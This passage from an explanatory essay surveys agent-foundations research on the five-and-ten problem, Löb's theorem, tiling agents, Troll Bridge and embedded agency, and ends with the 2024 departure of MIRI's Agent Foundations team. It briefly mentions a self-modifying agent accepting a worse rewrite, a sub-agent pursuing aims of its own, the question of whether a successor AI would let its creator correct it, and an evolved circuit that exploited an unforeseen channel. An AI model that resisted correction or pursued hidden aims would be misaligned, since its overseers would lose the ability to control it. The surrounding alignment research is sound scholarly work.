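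The same goes for a satisficer, an agent that wants a payoff of at least some fixed number. Fallenstein's example sets the goal at U ≥ 7. Given the two bills, the agent can prove "if I take the $10, then U ≥ 7" from the universe's code, and take the $10. It could take the $5 only after proving "if I take the $5, then U ≥ 7". An agent with a sound proof system never acts on such a proof, because taking the $5 would make the sentence false. The system may still prove the sentence, which is vacuously true because the agent takes the $10.

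A drawback of satisficing is that someone has to choose the threshold. If the goal is U ≥ 5, either bill meets it, and the agent may take the $5 without any error in its reasoning. The 2013 announcement calls satisficing "too weak" as a general decision rule.

One might hope that the problem is confined to perfect maximisers, which nobody could build anyway. A realistic agent usually can't find the best action, let alone prove that it is the best. Fallenstein's answer is the "meliorizer", an agent with a fallback action that it takes unless it can prove, within a time limit, that some other action is better. To abandon the fallback a₀ for an action a, it must find proofs of

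a → U = m and a₀ → U = n, with m > n.

Now suppose the fallback is the $10, and the agent proves "if I take the $5, I get 5" and "if I take the $10, I get 1". Since 5 is more than 1, it gives up the fallback and takes the $5. "I take the $10" is then false, so "if I take the $10, I get 1" is vacuously true. This involves no inconsistency in the proof system, and Fallenstein notes that Slepnev's construction of a self-fulfilling proof is easy to adapt to this agent.

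Demski and Garrabrant later used nearly the same program. They called its default a slight cheat, but Fallenstein's note gives a reason to take the design seriously. An agent has the same structure if, as a seemingly sensible precaution, it keeps its present code unless it can prove that a rewrite is better. Its present code is the fallback, and a spurious proof that keeping it would be disastrous could lead the agent to accept a worse rewrite.

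Demski and Garrabrant wrote that the results on Vingean reflection so far covered only limited decision procedures, such as satisficers. The agents that escape the five-and-ten problem in Fallenstein's note are thus the ones for which tiling results existed.

### Doubts about proof-based agents

Readers of the 2013 announcement questioned whether this work would matter for real AI. One commenter compared modelling a self-improving AI as a theorem prover to modelling it as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that tunes its own evaluation of positions. The commenter argued that there might be ten billion equally plausible models, so work on any one of them was very unlikely to be relevant, and suggested that it might be better to wait until the form of advanced AI was clearer.

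Yudkowsky replied that a first formal model is useful because it lets people state exactly what it cannot do. The announcement makes a related point about chess. A program that plays perfectly with unlimited computing power is a long way from Deep Blue, but someone who couldn't describe even that program would be confused about the game. The announcement also notes that the comparison might not carry over to self-modifying AI.

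Yudkowsky himself pointed out the most important gap in the draft. Its methods depend on a proved statement staying proved whatever else the agent learns, whereas new evidence can make a probable statement improbable. The draft offered only a very crude extension to agents that maximise expected utility.

### Replacing proof with probability

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, shows that the obstacle also arises outside arithmetic, in the standard logics of knowledge and belief, once they can express self-referential sentences such as "if I believe this sentence, then P". Löb's theorem then holds if the agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs by "if… then" reasoning, believes that it has the beliefs it has, and believes every theorem of the logic.

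Most logics of belief also include the reasonable-looking axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction. Combined with Löb's theorem, this axiom implies that the agent *does* believe a contradiction. Logics of knowledge usually include the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true, which, again with Löb's theorem, implies that the agent knows every sentence, true or false. A defender of these logics could ban self-referential sentences, but Ahrenbach answers that people can reason about such sentences and that game theorists already rely on a self-referential definition of common knowledge.

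Probabilistic reasoning does not satisfy all these conditions. If "believes" means "gives a probability of at least 90%", an agent can believe both A and "if A, then B" while giving B only 80%, so the usual proof of Löb's theorem fails. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the theorem fails for probabilistic reasoning, but did not use this to prove that any agent tiles. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketched tiling results for UDT.

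In Demski and colleagues' framework, an agent has a policy π that assigns an action to each observation, and some actions change what the policy does elsewhere. An agent trusts its other decisions if it does not strictly prefer to modify them. UDT 1.1, Dai's revised version of UDT, picks a whole policy at once. To show that such an agent trusts its other decisions, Demski and colleagues need only assume that the world is fair, meaning that utility depends on what a policy ends up doing and not on how it gets there. Any self-modifying policy then has the same utility as one that behaves identically from the start, so the agent never has a reason to prefer the self-modifying policy.

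They found this unsatisfying because one enormous calculation settles every choice in advance, so the agent never has to trust its other decisions. UDT 1.0 looks more realistic because it chooses each action separately and can be uncertain about its other choices, but it can also fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent chooses between a green and a red button, forgets its choice, and then chooses again, knowing this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing for pressing one of each. If it assigns probability q to its other choice being green, pressing green is worth 10q and pressing red is worth 5(1 − q). It therefore presses red whenever q is below one third, and it would gain from a modification that forced it to press green both times.

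A theorem about UDT 1.0 has to exclude such traps. One version simply assumes that if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own overall, each of its actions also looks at least as good on its own. Demski and colleagues call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". Their main theorem makes the agent do more of the reasoning. It concerns a modifying action m, taken at observation o, that forces the response b at one other observation o′. The argument runs as follows:

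1. Doing m is worth the same as pretending to do m, given that the agent would respond with b at o′ anyway.
2. This is worth no more than the best available pair, made up of a non-modifying action at o and any response at o′.
3. The agent expects to do at least as well if it leaves the response at o′ to a calculation that looks for the best pair.
4. It is certain that its ordinary decision rule would pick the same response at o′ as that calculation.
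5. It is also certain that it follows its ordinary rule, so this condition adds nothing to what it knows. What remains is the value of the best non-modifying action at o.

So m is worth no more than an action that modifies nothing. The agent reaches this conclusion without knowing which response it will give at o′, as the Vingean principle requires.

Demski and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are strong. Each modification may change only one response and may not trigger further modifications. Step 3 requires the agent to know or overestimate how good its future choice will be before it knows what that choice is. They compare this to knowing the value of one's next chess move before finding the move, and consider it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. The proof also needs a probability distribution that assigns probabilities to statements about its own expectations,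 and the framework they cite for this is not computationally feasible.

A realistic agent would lack a sensible prior as well. Logical inductors can start with almost arbitrary beliefs about mathematics, and UDT would commit the agent to acting on them. Demski and colleagues want the agent to use what it later works out whenever that helps, and they illustrate this with a counterfactual mugging in which the coin has an unknown bias. The predictor asks the agent for $10 on heads, and on tails gives it $100 if it would have paid on heads. Before the toss that counts, the predictor shows the agent some practice tosses. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after those particular tosses, the agent should learn from them and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over every possible run of practice tosses, the agent should ignore them and always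 pay. Extending this to mathematics is difficult because it is unclear what counts as an observation when an agent learns by thinking.

The theorems also do not solve the five-and-ten problem. UDT 1.0 rates an action by E(u | π*(o) = a), the expected utility given "I do a". Demski and colleagues note that this condition is neither a contradiction nor a tautology if the agent does not already know its own policy. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent does know it. Once Emmy is certain that she will take one bill, the formula gives 0/0 for the other.

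The main theorem requires certainty about the decision rule but not about the action it selects. That distinction is hard to maintain for an agent that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, because it could work out its action from the rule. The follow-up *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* interprets the 2025 theorem as assuming such omniscience and tries to replace it with learning. Its approach, however, requires the agent to explore to reach the best possible policy.

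## Embedded Agency and its case for alignment, 2018 to 2026

Demski and Garrabrant put the Löbian obstacle and the five-and-ten problem in different parts of their agenda, but they trace both to the agent being inside its world. An agent like Emmy has no fixed input and output channels. She is smaller than her environment, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. These complications suggested the agenda's four parts, but do not match them one to one.

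The first topic is decision theory, which concerns how such an agent can choose. The usual method takes a function from actions to payoffs and returns the action with the highest payoff. Emmy has no such function, only a world that already contains her and whatever she is going to do. The five-and-ten problem illustrates one open problem, the lack of a theory of logical counterfactuals. Demski and Garrabrant also ask how an agent should treat copies and reliable predictions of itself, and how to combine UDT with uncertainty about mathematics.

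The second part, embedded world-models, concerns what Emmy can know. A Bayesian learner starts with a list of possible worlds and rules them out as evidence comes in. Emmy cannot store even one fully accurate model of the world, because it would have to include a full model of her, so the true world is not on her list. Robust delegation includes the Löbian obstacle and the questions of how a successor can learn the goals of a less intelligent creator and why it would let that creator correct it.

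Subsystem alignment deals with conflict inside the agent. An agent that wants to save the world might set up a sub-agent to make money, and the sub-agent might propose plans that make money but ruin the world. Such conflict can also arise by accident, since a search through a rich enough space of programs may find one with aims of its own.

### The view from outside

Demski and Garrabrant think people find the five-and-ten problem easy because they look at it from outside. Whoever states the puzzle describes the bills and the payoffs first and then supplies an agent. If that agent does badly, they can try another. They have already divided the world into an agent and "the rest of the universe with a hole for the agent", and the payoff depends on what goes into the hole. Making that division is most of the work of solving the problem. Emmy, the embedded agent, cannot observe how the payoff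 would vary with different agents in her place, because she only sees the world with herself in it.

Demski and Garrabrant allow that there may be no correct counterfactuals and that agents may simply make them up. But they argue that this would still not explain how people successfully make decisions.

In a comment reposted under Demski and Garrabrant's 2018 post, a reader, Konstantin Surkov, asked what part of this resists formalisation, since humans reason about their own actions and take the $10 without difficulty. Demski replied that someone who knows they will take the $10 may have an absurd idea of what taking the $5 would involve, such as having gone blind. This does no harm, because they take the $10 anyway. But a formal agent can know it is taking the $5 and have the absurd idea about the $10.

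Another reader, Ian Televan, suggested that people manage by being "selectively blind", imagining each action without asking how they came to choose it. Demski agreed that many people share this intuition. The idea lacks a rule for which facts to ignore that reliably gives good results. Televan also doubted that the program in the example had failed at anything, since it was never programmed to maximise. Demski answered that a designer who had not heard of spurious proofs might write such a program by accident, and that someone had once seriously proposed something like it.

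The five-and-ten problem requires cutting one agent-shaped piece out of the world, while Newcomblike problems, such as the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, require cutting out several. It seems natural to say that an agent controls its exact copies completely and its rough copies less, but nobody has a general way to calculate how much less. Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent that makes the same choice as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite choice otherwise. A person can draw the right diagram for this by hand, but deriving it from a detailed description of the world is much harder, especially when the opponent's program resembles the agent's without referring to it.

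Other agents in the environment also bring back the problem with self-knowledge. A predictor can steer an agent by choosing what to tell it about its own future actions. The agent can defend itself by choosing in advance how to respond to each thing it might learn. Demski and Garrabrant show the value of this with a card game. Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob. Bob, who does best by being honest, then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars.

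If Alice has a low card, showing it costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, and she loses $1 whenever she has one, an average of 50 cents a game. If she never shows her card, Bob puts the probability of a high card at one half, and she loses 25 cents every time. She therefore does better to hide even a low card. UDT recommends this, but only if Alice's earlier self could foresee every situation she might face. An embedded agent must be able to think of new possibilities, so its decision theory also depends on solving the problem of world-models.

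### Whether a little doubt is enough

Many people object that no real agent is certain what it will do, because it may know its source code perfectly but cannot know its hardware perfectly. Demski and Garrabrant reply that the spurious proof often still arises, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can reason the same way about the case in which it does.

Their other reply uses the example of a cosmic ray, in which an agent associates the path it doesn't take with being damaged. Soares and Fallenstein had already used a version in which the agent takes the *best* action only if a ray hits it. This agent reasons that if it took the best action, it would have been hit and would pay a large sum to have itself reset, so the action looks expensive. It treats the damage that might cause the action as a result of the action.

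A reader called Gurkenglas proposed a more careful use of doubt. The agent chooses a probability p of taking the $10, and p can never be exactly 0 or 1. Its payoff is a straight-line function of p, and it searches for a proof of which line is the right one. Suppose it proves the spurious line, on which the $5 pays 5 and the $10 pays 0. It then picks the smallest possible p, call it ε, and expects 5 − 5ε. But it actually gets

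5(1 − ε) + 10ε = 5 + 5ε.

Acting on the proof would make its conclusion false, so the Löbian loop does not close.

Garrabrant answered that this is exploration, since the agent sometimes takes the $10. Gurkenglas then made ε infinitesimal, so that the unlikely action would never happen in practice. Garrabrant replied that the agent now has a private source of randomness and a guarantee that this randomness affects nothing else. In effect, the designer has given the agent a ready-made causal counterfactual.

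He added an example with a twin. Two agents with the same code each choose between the two bills, and a checker pays both nothing if their choices differ. The agent can prove that they will choose alike, so its payoff is 5 + 5p. Garrabrant argued that it can also prove, by Löb's theorem, that its twin takes the $5, so its payoff is 5 − 5p. If the agent falls back on the $5 when its proofs conflict, both twins take the $5, which makes the conclusion of the second proof true. The proposal had protected the agent from proofs about itself but not from proofs about a copy of itself.

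Gurkenglas replied that each twin has its own random bit, so the agent cannot prove that they will choose alike. If both aim for the $10, the expected payoff is 10(1 − ε)² + 5ε², which is almost 10. This works if the two bits are independent and the agent knows that its twin has one. The solution builds a boundary around every copy, but the agenda's question was how an agent could find those boundaries for itself.

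A blunter repair gives the universe's code an explicit slot for the agent's program. Emmy then calculates what the universe would pay if that slot held a program that just returns 10. That program contains no proof search, so her reasoning about it cannot become self-referential. Demski accepted in the same discussion that an agent with such a boundary has no five-and-ten problem, but he wanted to do without the boundary. If Emmy replaces only her own program and not her twin's, she also defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma, as a causal decision theorist does.

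### The troll under the bridge

The chicken rule and the related method of looking for the highest provable payoff stop spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem. Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019) describes a case in which another Löbian argument still misleads agents with these protections. Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat.

An agent can cross a river by a bridge, for a payoff of 10, or wade through the stream, for a payoff of 0. A troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses it for a dumb reason, for a payoff of −10. In the first version, the troll does this if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic, the system the agent reasons in, is inconsistent. The agent searches for proofs of each action's payoff and takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove.

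Let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10".

1. Suppose that B is provable and that the agent crosses anyway.
2. By its code, it crosses only if it has also proved that crossing pays 10 or 0.
3. Arithmetic can verify that the agent crosses. It therefore proves two different payoffs, so it is inconsistent.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
5. So if B is provable, B is true. The agent's own system can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □B → B.
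6. By Löb's theorem, it proves B.
7. The agent can also prove that wading pays 0, so it wades.

An agent that acts only on proofs is partly justified in avoiding this bridge, because it cannot prove that arithmetic is consistent. Demski objects that the agent should be unsure what would happen if it crossed, but is instead certain that the bridge would explode, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

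The agent's failure is harder to justify when it uses probabilities. It now takes the action with the higher expected payoff, and it follows a chicken rule that makes it cross if it gives crossing a probability of 0. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of that rule. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing has a payoff of −10. If it crosses, it must be following the chicken rule, since the expected payoff would not lead it to cross, and so the troll blows up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, the agent proves that crossing has a payoff of −10 and does not cross.

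This argument does not depend on the size of the loss. The agent would refuse to cross even if it would lose only 0.000001 in an explosion and thought its logic was almost certainly sound.

Exploration does not help if the troll counts it as another dumb reason to cross. Demski reports, without giving the proof, that an exploring agent based on a logical inductor might cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, then discover the Löbian argument and stop crossing.

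One reader thought the agent's reasoning sounded sane in plain English: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so I must have proved my own consistency, so I am inconsistent and the bridge will blow up. Demski agreed that this reasoning was not obviously pathological. But he compared the agent to a chess player who rejects a move because only a mad player would make it, without first working out what the move does. The move may seem mad only because the player has already ruled it out.

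In his view, agents need the chicken rule to block spurious proofs, which are much more common than troll bridges, but the rule also exposes them to the troll. He allowed that the case might be too hard to solve and that agents might have to accept this weakness.

### MIRI's reasons and the doubts about them

The five-and-ten problem interests Demski and Garrabrant because it exposes a confusion about the consequences of actions, one that remains even when the agent knows everything about the world and only has to pick the larger sum of money. They explicitly deny that their reason for studying such agents is that they expect future machines to have trouble inferring their own actions.

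*Embedded Curiosities*, the last post in MIRI's 2018 series, makes the same denial more broadly. It does not predict AI systems written in second-order logic or disasters caused by systems that are "too Bayesian", and in most cases it does not tie a research problem directly to a particular failure. It argues that today's basic concepts of agency work badly for agents inside their world, and that developers who still rely on those concepts when they build powerful optimisers will be in a bad position. They are unlikely to resolve the confusion just by making systems more capable, because brute-force search can produce a capable system that nobody understands, as evolution did with the human brain.

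Soares and Fallenstein had earlier explained why testing is not enough. They cite a genetic algorithm that was supposed to evolve an oscillating circuit but instead turned tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A system smarter than its designers may meet situations they neither tested nor imagined, so the designers need to know why its way of deciding should work there. They argue that someone who cannot define the best decision even in theory is probably not ready to design a practical shortcut for finding it.

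They also considered what to do if the theory arrived too late or did not exist. An AI system might work out which decision theory people would choose if they had longer to think. But people would first have to trust the system's decisions enough to give it that job.

The research on the five-and-ten problem contains no report of a deployed model making this mistake. Demski's discussion of Troll Bridge suggests one reason. A typical reinforcement-learning agent, which learns from rewards, does not act on proofs about itself. If it starts out optimistic about the bridge, it crosses and keeps crossing. Such an agent can still underrate an action and never try it, but this error does not depend on Löb's theorem.

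Since MIRI was not predicting a specific failure, the absence of one does not refute its case. It does make the case hard to test. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, wrote that the account of how this kind of research helps alignment "has been vague", and they separated four arguments that people had run together:

- The research has useful by-products, such as a better understanding of how flawed decision procedures fail.
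- It makes people less confused about agency, without which they cannot align advanced AI. Supporters compare this to needing calculus before building a Moon rocket.
- It will yield a theory precise enough to build at least one advanced system that people understand.
- It will yield a theory that predicts roughly what *any* advanced system will do, including one produced by machine learning.

"Embedded Curiosities" relies on the argument about confusion. That argument does not require a finished theory, so it survives the objection that no theory of rationality will ever be exact enough to build with. But clearer concepts must still be useful to people who train neural networks, and there are serious doubts that they would be. AIXI is about as complete a theory of an ideal agent as anyone has, but sceptics say such theories have not helped engineers predict or repair faults in working systems.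 They also argue that training on human demonstrations and feedback could make a system's reasoning trustworthy without a general theory of reasoning.

Demski and Garrabrant compare themselves to a theorist whose model a programmer dismisses as too slow to run. The theorist made the model to understand something that also matters in faster programs, not to run it. This is a fair defence of idealised models in general, but it does not show that spurious counterfactuals matter in the systems people build.

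Schwarz had criticised FDT for lacking a theory of logical counterfactuals. People outside MIRI have also worked on this problem. The philosopher Alexander Kocurek examines it in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*.

### After MIRI

In June 2024, MIRI (2024) announced that its Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had grown increasingly pessimistic as AI advanced that its work would produce significant results in time. MIRI was by then trying to persuade policymakers and the public to shut down frontier AI development. Its leaders had considered giving the team a new focus, or sponsoring it as an independent group with its own funding, before deciding to part ways. They praised the team's work and raised no technical objection.

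In the comments on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), a reader asked why an organisation that wanted a pause in AI development would not sponsor the research the pause was supposed to make time for. Someone from MIRI replied that the leadership did not have enough hope in Agent Foundations to keep supporting it, but that they themselves thought it was good that the work existed. Another commenter reported that a new organisation, the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), had applied for funding on behalf of several former MIRI researchers but had received relatively little.

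Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024) that he would continue his research, mainly on tiling. He also wanted to work more openly. Highly secretive research at MIRI had left him feeling somewhat burned out, and he thought the lack of outside feedback had slowed the work.

By mid-2025 he had found a private donor, who was to send him $100,000 through Manifund, a funding site. He wrote in his request there that he knew of nobody else still working on tiling except the students he was taking on. Four of them had joined him through AI Safety Camp, a training programme, and had helped improve his latest paper. He thought the biggest problem with the research was that it was slow. Many people expected superintelligence within a few years, but abstract work like this often takes decades to find applications. More researchers might speed it up, and so might AI systems that could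 do the work themselves, though perhaps too late.

Others, among them Duclaux and colleagues and Levine, continued to work on the underlying mathematics in 2026.
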